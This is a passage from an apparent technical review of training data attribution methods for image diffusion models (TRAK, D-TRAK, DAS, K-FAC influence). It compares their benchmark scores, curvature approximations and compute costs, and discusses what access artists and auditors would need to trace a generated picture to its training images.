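Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead view the squared norm as the denoising loss with the true noise replaced by zero. In TRAK's formula, this replacement changes the curvature matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ as well as the two gradients, because TRAK builds the matrix from products of the training gradients, an approximation known as the empirical Fisher.

This side effect comes from the empirical Fisher approximation, which contains the prediction errors even though the second derivatives of a squared error largely don't depend on them. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead use K-FAC influence functions, which rely on a form of the Gauss–Newton matrix, $2\,\mathbb{E}[J^\top J]$. The true noise doesn't appear in this matrix, so replacing the noise with zero doesn't change it.

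Mlodozeniec and colleagues' mathematics suggests how this might explain D-TRAK's better scores, although they do not say that it does. They show that averaging $J^\top\eta\eta^\top J$ over random vectors $\eta$ whose entries are independent with variance 1 gives an estimate of $J^\top J$. At high noise levels, the predicted noise is roughly such a vector, so D-TRAK's matrix may be closer to the Gauss–Newton matrix than TRAK's is. The match can only be loose, because the same noise also determines the noisy image at which the program evaluates $J$, and because D-TRAK averages gradients over timesteps before multiplying them.

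They also report that K-FAC influence functions, which use gradients of the ordinary loss, had a higher LDS than D-TRAK in all their settings. The ordinary loss can therefore give good scores if the rest of the formula is better. They describe D-TRAK's changes as tuned to the benchmark and lacking theoretical motivation. They found that TRAK and D-TRAK often fail completely when $\lambda$ is too small.

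However, their own experiments show a smaller version of the same puzzle. The gradient of the plain denoising loss predicted changes in the bound on the picture's probability better than the gradient of the bound did. They changed only the query's gradient in that test, not the curvature matrix or the training gradients, so the curvature can't be the reason. The two functions differ only in how they weight the timesteps, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that losses at noisier timesteps often predict changes at less noisy ones well, sometimes better than the loss at the correct timestep does.

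### What remains unexplained

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues compared the functions again, this time using a newer type of network on CIFAR-10 and estimating the curvature layer by layer, without random projection. To judge the scores, they removed the top-ranked training images and measured how reliably the regenerated pictures changed more than they did after random removal. On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

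| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Gradient of the summed output | 0.835 |
| Gradient of the squared norm instead | 0.814 |
| Gradient of the denoising loss instead | 0.757 |
| Separate noise draws for the query and the training images | 0.758 |
| Gradient lengths kept | 0.783 |
| Sampled Gauss–Newton matrix | 0.792 |
| Prediction error $r_j$ added | 0.832 |
| Prediction error and leverage added | 0.838 |

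The denoising loss also comes last on this test, which doesn't measure the loss, so D-TRAK's advantage doesn't come only from tuning on the LDS. The summed output and the squared norm differ by less than the full method's standard error of about 0.027, while the gap to the denoising loss is nearly three times that. Using the same noise draw for the query and the training images matters as much as the choice of function, which again suggests that random variation in the gradients is a large part of the problem.

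On the same kind of test, DAS scored higher than D-TRAK on CIFAR-10 (0.762 to 0.671) and ArtBench-10 (0.804 to 0.720). It also scored higher on MS COCO (0.733 to 0.711), but that difference was within the margin of error.

The experiment doesn't settle the dispute about curvature. The layer-by-layer matrix is also an empirical Fisher, built from the observed gradients, so changing the function may have changed the matrix too. But switching to a sampled Gauss–Newton matrix, the type that Mlodozeniec and colleagues recommend, made the scores worse. A cleaner test would use the squared norm for only the gradients or only the curvature matrix.

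In the table, adding the prediction error back makes no real difference to the scores, and this is the hardest result to explain. According to the derivation, the error on a training image determines how strongly that image changed the weights, so leaving it out should make the scores worse. Yet functions whose gradients ignore the error, such as the plain sum of the outputs, rank the training images better than the loss the model was trained on, and nobody has yet derived why from first principles.

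## Approximating the curvature of the training loss

Curvature enters the influence function through the inverse Hessian, which converts a training image's gradient into a prediction of how the weights would move if the image were removed. Suppose the gradient has size 1 in two directions, and the training loss has a curvature of 100 in one and 0.01 in the other. The predicted movement is then 10,000 times larger in the flatter direction. Errors in the curvature also matter most where it is small. Underestimating the 0.01 by 0.005 doubles the predicted movement, while the same error in the 100 makes almost no difference.

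The exact Hessian of a diffusion model's loss is too large to store or invert. Because the loss isn't convex, its curvature can also be negative in some directions and zero in others, and the Hessian has no inverse if the curvature is zero in any direction. The K-FAC influence functions of Mlodozeniec and colleagues avoid these problems by replacing the Hessian with a Gauss–Newton matrix and then approximating that with products of much smaller matrices.

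### Two Gauss–Newton matrices

For one noisy image, let $J$ again be the derivatives of the predicted noise with respect to the weights, and $r = \epsilon_\theta - \epsilon$ the prediction error. Differentiating the squared error twice gives two terms:

$$\nabla^2\lVert\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon\rVert^2 = 2J^\top J + 2\sum_i r_i\,\nabla^2\epsilon_{\theta,i}$$

The sum runs over the pixel values. The term $2J^\top J$ comes from the curvature of the squared error, and the sum from the curvature of the network itself. The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps only $2J^\top J$, which treats the network's output as linear in its weights. This matrix never has negative curvature, because $v^\top J^\top J v = \lVert Jv\rVert^2$ for any direction $v$.

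The omitted sum would be zero if the model made no errors, but a diffusion model always makes errors because many clean images could have produced the same noisy one. For an ideal denoiser, these errors average to zero for each noisy image, so the omitted sum also averages to zero. For a real model, both averages are only close to zero.

More generally, one can split any loss into an inner function of the weights and a convex outer function, and linearise the inner one. Each split gives a different generalised Gauss–Newton matrix. Mlodozeniec and colleagues distinguish two for diffusion models:

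| Name | Linearised function | Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| $G_{\text{model}}$ | Predicted noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ | $2\,\mathbb{E}[J^\top J]$ |
| $G_{\text{loss}}$ | Exponential of minus the loss, $e^{-\ell}$ | $\frac1N\sum_n\nabla\ell(\theta,x_n)\,\nabla\ell(\theta,x_n)^\top$ |

$G_{\text{loss}}$ is the empirical Fisher from the previous section. The earlier TRAK variants use it without naming it. With the projected loss gradients $P^\top\nabla\ell(\theta,x_n)$ as the rows of $\Phi$, their curvature matrix is

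$$\Phi^\top\Phi = P^\top\Big(\sum_n\nabla\ell(\theta,x_n)\,\nabla\ell(\theta,x_n)^\top\Big)P = N\,P^\top G_{\text{loss}}\,P.$$

Journey-TRAK uses exactly this matrix, and D-TRAK uses the same construction with gradients of the squared norm.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prefer $G_{\text{model}}$ because it needs a weaker assumption. $G_{\text{model}}$ equals the Hessian whenever the network's output is linear in the weights, whereas $G_{\text{loss}}$ requires $e^{-\ell}$ to be linear in the weights. For a model with one weight and loss $(\theta-y)^2$, the true curvature is 2 everywhere, which $G_{\text{model}}$ matches. $G_{\text{loss}}$ gives the squared gradient, $4(\theta-y)^2$, which is 0.04 when the error is 0.1 and 4 when the error is 1. Scaling the curvature by a constant would not change a ranking, but errors differ between images and between directions in weight space, so $G_{\text{loss}}$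 can distort some directions more than others.

$G_{\text{loss}}$ also contains only one vector per training image, so with the 5,000 images of CIFAR-2 it has no inverse even after projection to the 32,768 dimensions used in these experiments.

Computing $J$ directly would take 3,072 backward passes for each noisy CIFAR image. The program instead uses the random-vector estimate of $J^\top J$ from the previous section. It adds random noise $\eta$ to the network's own prediction, treats the result as the target, and differentiates the squared error. This gives $-2J^\top\eta$ in one backward pass.

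### K-FAC for one layer

$G_{\text{model}}$ still has one row for every weight in the network. K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) makes it manageable by dropping all interactions between layers and simplifying the block that remains for each layer.

Take a layer that multiplies an input vector $a$ by a weight matrix $W$. Let $b$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for $W$ is then the outer product $ba^\top$. Written as one long vector, this is the Kronecker product $a\otimes b$, which replaces each entry of $a$ with that entry times the whole of $b$. The layer's curvature block is an average over images, timesteps and noise draws, and K-FAC replaces this average of products with a product of averages:

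$$\mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top\otimes bb^\top\right] \approx \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]}_{A}\otimes\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[bb^\top]}_{B}$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries and takes up 4 terabytes. $A$ and $B$ have a million entries each and take up 8 megabytes together. Their Kronecker product is also easy to invert, because $(A\otimes B)^{-1} = A^{-1}\otimes B^{-1}$. To multiply a gradient matrix $V$ by the inverse, the program computes $B^{-1}VA^{-1}$ without forming the full block.

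The approximation is exact if the sizes of $a$ and $b$ are unrelated. But if both are single numbers that equal 2 for one image and 0 for another, the average of $a^2b^2$ is 8, while K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$ by the average of $b^2$, which are both 2, and gets 4.

Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, or EK-FAC, fixes this kind of error. It finds the eigenvectors of $A$ and $B$, whose Kronecker products are perpendicular directions in the space of the layer's weights. K-FAC estimates the curvature along each direction as an eigenvalue of $A$ times an eigenvalue of $B$. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the average squared gradient along each one, which gives the correct 8 in the example. To apply the inverse, the program rotates a gradient into these directions, divides each entry by the measured curvature, and rotates back. This requires storing one extra number per weight. EK-FAC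 can't correct the directions themselves if they differ from the principal directions of the true curvature block.

Layers in an image network usually apply the same weights at many positions in the image. The "expand" version of K-FAC treats each position as a separate example, while the "reduce" version adds up the positions before taking outer products. The expand version worked noticeably better for diffusion models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use it with the eigenvalue correction and call the method K-FAC Influence.

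### Memory and computing time

Random projection shortens the gradients, whereas K-FAC keeps them at full length and simplifies the matrix, so a different part takes up the most memory in each method. The table shows the memory use for a CIFAR-10 model with 38.3 million parameters, using 200 generated images and 50,000 training images.

| Stored item | K-FAC | TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse curvature matrix | 1.57 GB | 4.29 GB |
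| Training gradients | none | 6.55 GB |
| Query gradients | 7.66 GB | 0.03 GB |

K-FAC first multiplies the query gradients by the inverse matrix and stores the results at one byte per number. This rounding hardly changes the ranking. K-FAC then computes the gradient of each training image in turn, takes its dot products with the stored results and discards it.

The arrangement works well for a fixed batch of queries. If new queries keep arriving, the program has to go through the training set again for each batch or store every training gradient at full length. At one byte per number, storing the gradients would take about 1.9 terabytes for CIFAR-10, compared with 6.55 gigabytes for TRAK.

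K-FAC also takes longer than TRAK. On one A100 GPU, estimating the curvature for CIFAR-10 took 35 hours and computing the training gradients took almost 6 more. TRAK needed about 15 and a half hours in total.

### Damping

Papers on K-FAC usually call the ridge term $\lambda I$, which TRAK also uses, damping. In a direction with curvature $h$, the program divides by $h+\lambda$ instead of $h$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the multiplier hardly changes for a curvature of 1 but drops from a million to about 100 for a curvature of 0.000001.

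The right amount of damping depends on the rest of the method. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) traced the fall in TRAK's accuracy at large projection dimensions to insufficient damping. In their tests on classifiers and a language model, TRAK did poorly with 8,192 dimensions and little damping, but with enough damping, that projection gave a better LDS than a smaller one.

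They also propose a way to choose $\lambda$ without retraining. Let $g$ be the gradient of the output function and $F$ the empirical Fisher, and define

$$t_k = g^\top(F+\lambda I)^{-k}F\,g, \qquad \xi = \frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1\,t_3}}.$$

The ratio $\xi$ lies between 0 and 1. When $\lambda$ is much larger than every curvature in $F$, the damped matrix is nearly a multiple of the identity and $\xi$ is close to 1. When $\lambda$ is tiny and the curvatures vary widely, a few flat directions dominate the score and $\xi$ is close to 0. The rule is to pick the $\lambda$ that makes the average $\xi$ over a set of queries closest to 0.5. For image classifiers and a music model, this choice gave LDS values well above those for $\lambda=0$ and often near the best possible. Wang, Deng and colleagues did not test the rule on image diffusion models.

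### Results with and without tuning

Mlodozeniec and colleagues report each LDS twice, once with the damping that scored best on the benchmark and once with a default. The default was $10^{-8}$ for K-FAC. For TRAK and D-TRAK, it was $10^{-9}$, the smallest value that worked numerically. The table gives the LDS for predicting the denoising loss on generated images, with the default result in brackets.

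| Dataset | TRAK | D-TRAK | K-FAC | One retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 10.3 (1.3) | 20.9 (0.1) | 26.7 (26.2) | 50.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.9 (5.2) | 15.4 (0.9) | 22.6 (20.4) | 41.2 |
| ArtBench-10 | 9.8 (7.5) | 13.8 (1.0) | 16.9 (16.0) | 21.3 |

Untuned K-FAC beats tuned versions of both other methods on every dataset. Untuned D-TRAK is close to chance. TRAK's software stores gradients in a 16-bit format by default, which made the scores significantly worse. All the results in the table use 32 bits for TRAK and D-TRAK.

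The last column comes from retraining one model on each subset and using its loss as the prediction. Its scores are well below 100 because training is random and the benchmark averages five models per subset. K-FAC scores a little over half as high on the two CIFAR datasets and almost 80 per cent as high on ArtBench-10, so much of its remaining error on ArtBench-10 is noise that would also affect any single retrained model. The comparison omits DAS, which appeared at about the same time.

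The results of the removal test are less clear. For five generated pictures from each CIFAR model, Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed the top 2 or 10 per cent of training images, retrained, and measured the rise in the picture's denoising loss. TRAK and D-TRAK used the damping values that worked best for them on the LDS benchmark, so poor defaults didn't worsen their results.

| Average rise in loss | Random | TRAK | D-TRAK | K-FAC |
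|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2, 2% removed | 0.0019 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0030 |
| CIFAR-2, 10% removed | 0.0022 | 0.0031 | 0.0037 | 0.0044 |
| CIFAR-10, 2% removed | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0008 | 0.0007 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% removed | 0.0003 | 0.0008 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |

The standard errors are between 0.0003 and 0.0006. Five pictures are too few to distinguish K-FAC from D-TRAK, although Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe K-FAC as consistently better than the other methods.

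### Whether better curvature gives better scores

K-FAC Influence differs from TRAK in several ways, so its higher LDS doesn't show that $G_{\text{model}}$ is the better matrix. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues changed only the matrix and kept the K-FAC approximation, $G_{\text{model}}$ did only slightly better than $G_{\text{loss}}$. One reason the difference was small is that the expand version of K-FAC takes outer products before averaging over noise draws, which already gives $G_{\text{loss}}$ the directions it would otherwise lack. The eigenvalue correction improved the LDS in every configuration they tried.

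Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, compared curvature approximations on networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained classifiers on 1,617 tiny images of handwritten digits and retrained about 5,000 times for each setting. Influence estimates that used the exact Hessian or the full Gauss–Newton matrix usually had the highest LDS, followed by those that used the Gauss–Newton matrix without interactions between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC.

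The most harmful approximation depended on how long the network had trained. In an eight-layer network, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix accounted for 72 per cent of the total drop in LDS after 10 passes through the data, but only 5 per cent after 1,000. By then, ignoring the interactions between layers accounted for 47 per cent and the missing eigenvalue correction for 39 per cent, although the gaps between the methods had become much smaller. These networks had neither convolutions nor attention, the main components of most diffusion models, so the percentages may not apply to them.

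Other evidence is less favourable to elaborate corrections. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues at the end of the previous section, a sampled Gauss–Newton matrix gave worse scores than the empirical Fisher. *Under the Influence* (2026) includes a method that uses the cosine similarity of projected gradients with no curvature correction, and suggests that this choice isn't as poor as it seems. A more accurate curvature estimate probably helps when the rest of the formula follows the theory. If the formula uses a substitute output function or rescaled gradients, it is unclear whether the exact Hessian is still the right target.

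### Where influence functions fail on diffusion models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues report three results that are hard to square with the usual understanding of influence functions.

Gradients from a noisier timestep sometimes give better predictions than those from the correct one. Similarly, the gradient of the plain loss can predict the bound on a picture's probability better than the gradient of the bound itself. On CIFAR-2, K-FAC predicted the bound with an LDS of 27.1 using the loss gradient and 13.6 using the bound's gradient, both with tuned damping.

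The theory describes tiny changes, but the benchmark removes half the data. To test whether this mismatch explained the poor predictions, Mlodozeniec and colleagues halved the weight of the selected images instead of removing them. This should have improved the predictions, but gradients from noisier timesteps now gave predictions with the wrong sign, and gradients from the correct timestep failed completely for timesteps up to 200. The losses of the retrained models also moved in opposite directions at different timesteps, so the change of sign reflects how the models actually behave.

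**Removing data nearly always raises the loss.** On CIFAR-2, removing a random half of the data raised the losses at timesteps 1, 50 and 100 every time. K-FAC, however, predicts falls about as often as rises. The predicted changes were also too large, whereas earlier work on classifiers had found that influence functions predict changes that are too small.

The even split follows from the linear approximation. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training images add up to zero, and so do their influence scores. If the scores predict that removing one half of the data will raise the loss, they must predict that removing the other half will lower it by the same amount. The scores can't account for the tendency of a model to get worse when it is trained on less data, whichever half is removed. A more accurate Hessian would not correct this error. The error doesn't affect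 the LDS, because a shift that affects all subsets equally leaves their order unchanged.

Once the training set is large enough, the model assigns nearly the same probability to a generated image whichever half of the data is removed. This probability is the most natural quantity to examine in a copyright dispute, but there is little variation in it for any attribution score to predict.

### Learning which layers to trust

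The inverse curvature matrix gives some directions more weight than others on theoretical grounds. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* instead learns how much weight each part of the network should get. An ordinary gradient score is a sum over all the weights of the network, so one can split it into contributions $c_{nj}$ from groups of weights, such as single layers. The method multiplies each group's contribution by a learned non-negative number $w_j$:

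$$\tilde\tau_n = \sum_j w_j\,c_{nj}$$

Here $n$ is the training image and $j$ the group. Since nobody knows the true influences, the method learns from the scores themselves. It treats the $k$ images with the highest current scores as if they were truly influential, and chooses the weights to maximise

$$\frac{\text{average of the top } k \text{ scores}}{\sqrt{\sum_n\tilde\tau_n^2}}.$$

After each update, the method ranks the images again. With $k=1$, a group whose scores for four images are $(4,0,0,0)$ gets a ratio of 1, while one whose scores are $(1,-1,1,-1)$ gets 0.5. The method therefore favours groups whose scores are concentrated on a few images.

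The researchers justify this by modelling each group's contribution as the true influence times a sensitivity $\alpha_j$, plus independent noise with variance $\sigma_j^2$. The best weights are then proportional to $\alpha_j/\sigma_j^2$. If most training images have almost no influence on a given picture, the denominator of the ratio mainly measures noise. But the ratio would also be high for a group that consistently gives high scores to the wrong images, and the researchers acknowledge that the learned weights retain some of the biases of the original scores.

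The weights raised the LDS for all five methods on all four image-generation datasets. The table shows two of them. Each figure has a 95 per cent margin of about 1 point.

| Method | ArtBench-2, original | ArtBench-2, weighted | CIFAR-2, original | CIFAR-2, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn (last checkpoint only) | 17.63 | 22.02 | 1.39 | 8.48 |
| TRAK | 18.39 | 22.15 | 8.51 | 10.59 |
| Journey-TRAK | 11.56 | 16.00 | 6.03 | 8.39 |
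| D-TRAK | 22.72 | 25.15 | 10.17 | 12.18 |
| DAS | 30.47 | 31.58 | 12.66 | 13.79 |

TracIn, which has no inverse matrix, gained the most from learned weights. With them, it matched weighted TRAK on ArtBench-2, so a single number per group can provide much of the benefit of a curvature matrix on that dataset. Learned weights also improve estimates that already use a curvature matrix. On a small language model, they raised the LDS of EK-FAC from 15.14 to 18.33.

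Learning the weights takes less than a minute once the program has computed the contributions, but $k$ poses the same problem as damping. The reported results use the best $k$ from a search. On a dataset of 600 artificial Pokémon pictures, setting $k$ to 100 lowered TracIn's LDS from 9.34 to 6.23, which is worse than using no weights.

To see which weights give the most useful gradients, the researchers split the LoRA weights of a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model into 128 groups and measured D-TRAK's LDS using each group alone. The network is a U-Net, which compresses its input and then expands it again. Two blocks in the expanding half scored far higher than the rest. This is consistent with the earlier finding that DAS lost only about 2 points when it used that half alone. Within the attention layers, the matrices that produce the output were more informative than those that process the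 text prompt.

Different parts of the network also carried information about different features. The researchers learned separate weights for subject, style and background, using pictures whose prompts specified only one of them. They then measured how many of D-TRAK's top ten training images shared the relevant feature with a new picture, testing only subjects, styles and backgrounds not used to learn the weights. The learned weights raised the share from 19.4 to 50.6 per cent for subjects, from 61.8 to 73.0 for styles and from 17.5 to 26.6 for backgrounds. Like the tests of Concept-TRAK, this checks whether a training image contains the feature, not whether removing the image from the training data would change the output.

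The pattern seems to depend partly on the network, not only on the dataset. Weights learned on pictures from the *Naruto* cartoons still raised D-TRAK's LDS on ArtBench-2, from 22.72 to 23.61, though less than weights learned on ArtBench-2 itself. The weights don't always transfer between attribution methods, and DAS did slightly worse with D-TRAK's weights than with none. Weights learned in different settings had an average cosine similarity of 0.845, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because lists of positive numbers tend to have a high cosine similarity anyway.

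## What access to weights, gradients and training data the methods need

Computing any of the gradient-based scores described so far requires running the trained network on every training image and differentiating the result with respect to the weights. That takes the network's code, its final weights, the training images, and hardware that can run backward passes.

Computing the gradient also requires the noise schedule, because with the wrong one the network would receive inputs unlike those it was trained on. For a text-to-image model, the gradient also depends on each image's caption. Zheng and colleagues knew the captions because they fine-tuned the model themselves, using captions such as "a romanticism painting". An outsider would have to get them from the developer, who may have rewritten the ones that came with the images. The gradient also depends on how the images were prepared.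 Zheng and colleagues mirrored training images at random, so an exact gradient would average over both versions of each image.

Attribution for a latent diffusion model also requires the model's image encoder, because the denoising network takes latents as input. The attribution gradients don't cover the encoder's weights. For a latent model trained on ArtBench-10, Mlodozeniec and colleagues computed gradients for the 37.4 million weights of the denoising network and left out 83.6 million weights in pretrained parts. The scores therefore exclude any influence that other images had through the encoder's training.

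Some methods need more access than this. TID in the table is Liu and colleagues' method, which estimates the same kind of squared change as DAS but uses K-FAC instead of random projection.

| Method | Earlier checkpoints | Other trained models | Sampling trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Yes, usually a few | No | No |
| TRAK, original version | Can replace the other models | Yes, trained on random subsets | No |
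| TRAK, single model | No | No | No |
| Journey-TRAK | No | 100 for CIFAR-10 in 2023, but can run with one | Yes |
| D-TRAK | No | No | No |
| DAS | No | No | No |
| K-FAC Influence | No | No | Only if the output function is the trajectory's probability |
| TID | No | No | No |

A developer can save checkpoints during training, but a public release often contains only the final weights. For TracIn, Zheng and colleagues used checkpoints taken after 50, 100, 150 and 200 passes through the data. In the original TRAK, Park and colleagues also used the extra models to choose the cut-off for small scores, by testing candidate cut-offs against those models.

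Journey-TRAK needs the sampling trajectory. Whoever runs the sampler can save it or recreate it later from the prompt, settings and random seed, but someone who finds a generated picture on a website has only the final image. That image is enough for most of the methods in the table. Concept-TRAK also needs a prompt, because it compares the network's predictions with and without the concept's name.

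### Why a public interface can't supply the gradient

The gradient of the denoising loss, $2\,\mathbb{E}[J^\top(\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon)]$, depends on the Jacobian $J$. Each entry of $J$ is the rate at which one value in the predicted noise changes with one weight. For the CIFAR-10 model of Zheng and colleagues, $J$ has 3,072 rows and 35.7 million columns.

A public interface runs the network with one fixed set of weights and returns a finished picture. No matter how many pictures users request, they can't see what slightly different weights would have produced.

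Querying a trained model cannot always reveal how a training example influenced it, because two models can give identical outputs for every input even though the same example influences them differently. Suppose one model computes $ax$ and another computes $ax+b$, and training gives $a=2$ in both and $b=0$ in the second. Both then output $2x$. A training point at $x=0$ has no influence on the first model, because the output there is 0 whatever the value of $a$. In the second model, the same point affects $b$, so removing it can change every output.

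An interface that returned the predicted noise at every step would also be insufficient, because the user has to be able to differentiate the network or change its weights. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* that people seeking copyright protection against a proprietary model may not have this access. Their method instead compares image patches, which requires the training images but not the weights.

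### The one-time cost

Most of the computation in TRAK and D-TRAK goes into the training gradients, which the program can compute once and reuse. One gradient evaluation is a forward and a backward pass for one image at one timestep, so 50,000 images at 100 timesteps each require 5 million evaluations.

The program averages the 100 gradients for each image, which leaves 50,000 vectors of 35.7 million numbers each. Projecting each vector to $k = 32{,}768$ numbers reduces its size from 143 megabytes to 131 kilobytes. The table shows how the totals grow with the training set, assuming four bytes per number.

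| | 50,000 images | 1 billion images |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient evaluations | 5 million | 100 billion |
| Raw gradients | 7.1 TB | 143,000 TB |
| Projected gradients | 6.6 GB | 131 TB |
| Inverse curvature matrix | 4.3 GB | 4.3 GB |

The program can project each raw gradient and then discard it, so it never has to store them all. The averaging also reduces storage. The original DAS scores each timestep separately, which would require 100 projected vectors per image, or about 655 gigabytes for 50,000 images.

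The last two rows assume that the same $k$ is enough for any network. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that nobody has shown how $k$ should grow with network size in this setting, and that in the worst case it might have to grow in proportion. In that case, a network ten times larger would need 1,310 terabytes for the projected gradients of a billion images and 429 gigabytes for the inverse matrix.

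Mlodozeniec and colleagues needed 15.5 hours to run TRAK on CIFAR-10, and computing the training gradients took nearly all of that time. They used 250 samples per image and a slightly larger network, which works out to about 4.4 milliseconds per evaluation. At that rate, 5 million evaluations would take roughly 6 hours.

Zheng and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model for 200 passes through the data, which took 10 million evaluations, twice as many as attribution with 100 timesteps. But large text-to-image models may process each image only a few times during training. With five passes, attribution with 100 timesteps would take 20 times as many evaluations as training. Each evaluation is also less efficient in attribution, which needs a separate gradient for every image, while training needs only the sum of the gradients in a batch.

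Larger images and networks increase the computing time further. Liu and colleagues ran DAS on an H100, a newer data-centre graphics card, with networks of about 100 million weights. The time per image and timestep rose from 13.0 milliseconds for CIFAR-10 to 23.2 for MS COCO, whose images had four times as many pixels. At the slower rate, a billion images at 100 timesteps would take about 73 years on one card, or 27 days on 1,000 cards. A large developer could manage that for a network of this size. But FLUX.1 [dev], a text-to-image model that Black Forest Labs released in 2024, has 12 billion weights. One raw gradient would take up 48 gigabytes, and the computing time would probably be more than 100 times longer.

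*Traceprop* (2026) avoids the extra passes over the training set by saving gradients that the training run computes anyway. In tests on language models, it added a quarter as much overhead as the best existing tool at 1 billion parameters, and less than half as much at 6.9 billion. For a diffusion model, each saved gradient would come from one random timestep and from weights that were still changing, so the scores would probably be closer to TracIn's than to TRAK's. Only the developer can use this approach, and they must decide to use it before training.

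### The cost per query

Once the projected gradients are stored, a new query takes little computation. For 200 images from the CIFAR-10 model, Mlodozeniec and colleagues needed under 4 minutes to compute the gradients and about the same to compute the scores, a little over 2 seconds per image in total.

For a billion training images, the stored vectors would occupy 131 terabytes, and reading them would take longer than the arithmetic. A disk that delivers 5 gigabytes per second would need more than 7 hours. The operator would have to divide the data among many machines or process many queries in one pass.

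Journey-TRAK with 100 models needs a separate set of training gradients for each model. With the 4,096 numbers per gradient that Georgiev and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the 100 sets take up 82 gigabytes. A new query reuses the training gradients, but the program has to differentiate each of the 100 models again.

TID moves most of the computation from the one-time stage to the queries. It compares the training and query gradients under the same noise draw and squares the result before averaging, so it can't average the training gradients in advance. Storing them separately for 32 noise draws would take about a petabyte for CIFAR-10, so TID stores only the curvature factors and recomputes the training gradients for each batch of queries. Liu and colleagues measured the times and sizes below on one H100, and the numbers of evaluations follow from their compute formulas.

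| | DAS | TID |
|---|---|---|
| One-time computation, CIFAR-10 | 18.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| One-time computation, MS COCO | 38.1 hours | 6.4 hours |
| Storage, CIFAR-10 | 3.3 GB | 2.4 GB |
| Storage, MS COCO | 7.8 GB | 2.5 GB |
| Gradient evaluations for a single CIFAR-10 query | 100 | 1.6 million |
| Gradient evaluations per query in a batch of 1,000 | 100 | 1,632 |

TID takes more computation per query, but it scored higher than DAS in removal tests, with 0.889 against 0.804 on ArtBench-10 and 0.783 against 0.733 on MS COCO. TID would suit a dispute over a few pictures, while a service that pays artists for every generated image would need stored gradients or one of the lighter methods in the next section.

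With stored gradients, an operator can delete the training images and still answer new queries using TRAK, D-TRAK or the averaged form of DAS. TID needs the images, as does K-FAC Influence unless the operator has saved its training gradients at full length.

### Attribution for a LoRA model

A LoRA model has fewer trainable weights, so its gradients are smaller. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with 25.5 million LoRA weights and 5,000 paintings, the raw gradients would take up about 510 gigabytes and the projected ones 0.66 gigabytes. LoRA reduces computing time less than it reduces gradient size, because each backward pass still goes through the frozen layers to reach the LoRA matrices.

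A LoRA layer computes $(W_0+BA)u$ for an input $u$. Let $v$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradients for the two trainable matrices are

$$\nabla_B = v\,(Au)^\top \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla_A = B^\top v\,u^\top.$$

One can compute these for any image, including one from the original training of Stable Diffusion, and the TRAK formula will turn them into a score. For an image from the original training, the score estimates at most what would have happened if the image had been in the fine-tuning set. It doesn't estimate the effect of removing the image, because the image was never part of the fine-tuning loss that determined $A$ and $B$.

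The image's real influence came through $W_0$. Removing the image from the original training set would change $W_0$, and fine-tuning from the changed $W_0$ would produce a different $A$ and $B$. Estimating this influence would require the original training set, gradients for the full weights, and a calculation that follows the effect through both stages of training.

A ranking of the fine-tuning images also doesn't show how much they contributed as a group. The highest-ranked painting may have had only a small effect on a picture that depends mostly on the original training. Dividing a payment in proportion to the scores would still give all the money to the artists in the fine-tuning set.

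People often share LoRA files online without the fine-tuning images. Anyone with such a file and the base model can compute the gradient for a generated image, but has no training images to compare it with.

### Who can run these methods in 2026

A model's developer can run all of these methods if it has kept the exact weights that generated the picture and either the training data or stored gradients. Which methods outsiders can run depends on what the developer has released.

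Most published experiments use small datasets that anyone can download, such as CIFAR-10, ArtBench and MS COCO. Few larger models have both public weights and public training data. One example is CommonCanvas, a family of text-to-image models released in 2023 and trained on about 70 million Creative Commons photographs. Projected gradients for that many images would take up about 9 terabytes, which a university could store, but computing them would require a large cluster.

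Stable Diffusion's weights are public, but outsiders can recover only part of its original training set. Georgiev and colleagues give LAION-5B as the training set for version 2. LAION distributed links and captions rather than image files, and many of the links no longer work. LAION also withdrew the dataset in December 2023, after researchers found links to child abuse images, and released a cleaned version in 2024.

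Black Forest Labs published the weights of FLUX.1 [dev] but not the training images. An artist can compute the model's gradient for one of their own paintings, but the inverse matrix in a TRAK-style score depends on the whole training set. The artist could estimate the matrix from similar images, but the resulting score wouldn't show whether the painting was in the training set.

Midjourney publishes neither the weights of its commercial image generator nor the images it was trained on. Even an artist who could prove that a painting was in the training set could not compute the model's gradient for it without the weights.

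The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including large text-to-image models, to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template for these summaries, developers name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10 per cent of the web domains they scraped, measured by amount of content. Small companies have a lighter requirement for the domain list. The template doesn't require a list of individual works.

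An artist could learn from such a summary that a developer had scraped a particular portfolio website, which may be useful in a legal dispute. But the summary isn't enough to compute attribution scores, because it doesn't show which of the site's images the developer kept after filtering and doesn't include the image files or captions.

### Checking a developer's scores

Suppose a developer publishes the ten highest-scoring training images for each generated picture. An auditor checking the list would have to repeat the calculation with the same weights and training data. To match it exactly, the auditor would also need the projection's random seed, the noise draws, the timesteps, the damping value and the function the developer differentiated. Different random draws alone could change the order of images with similar scores.

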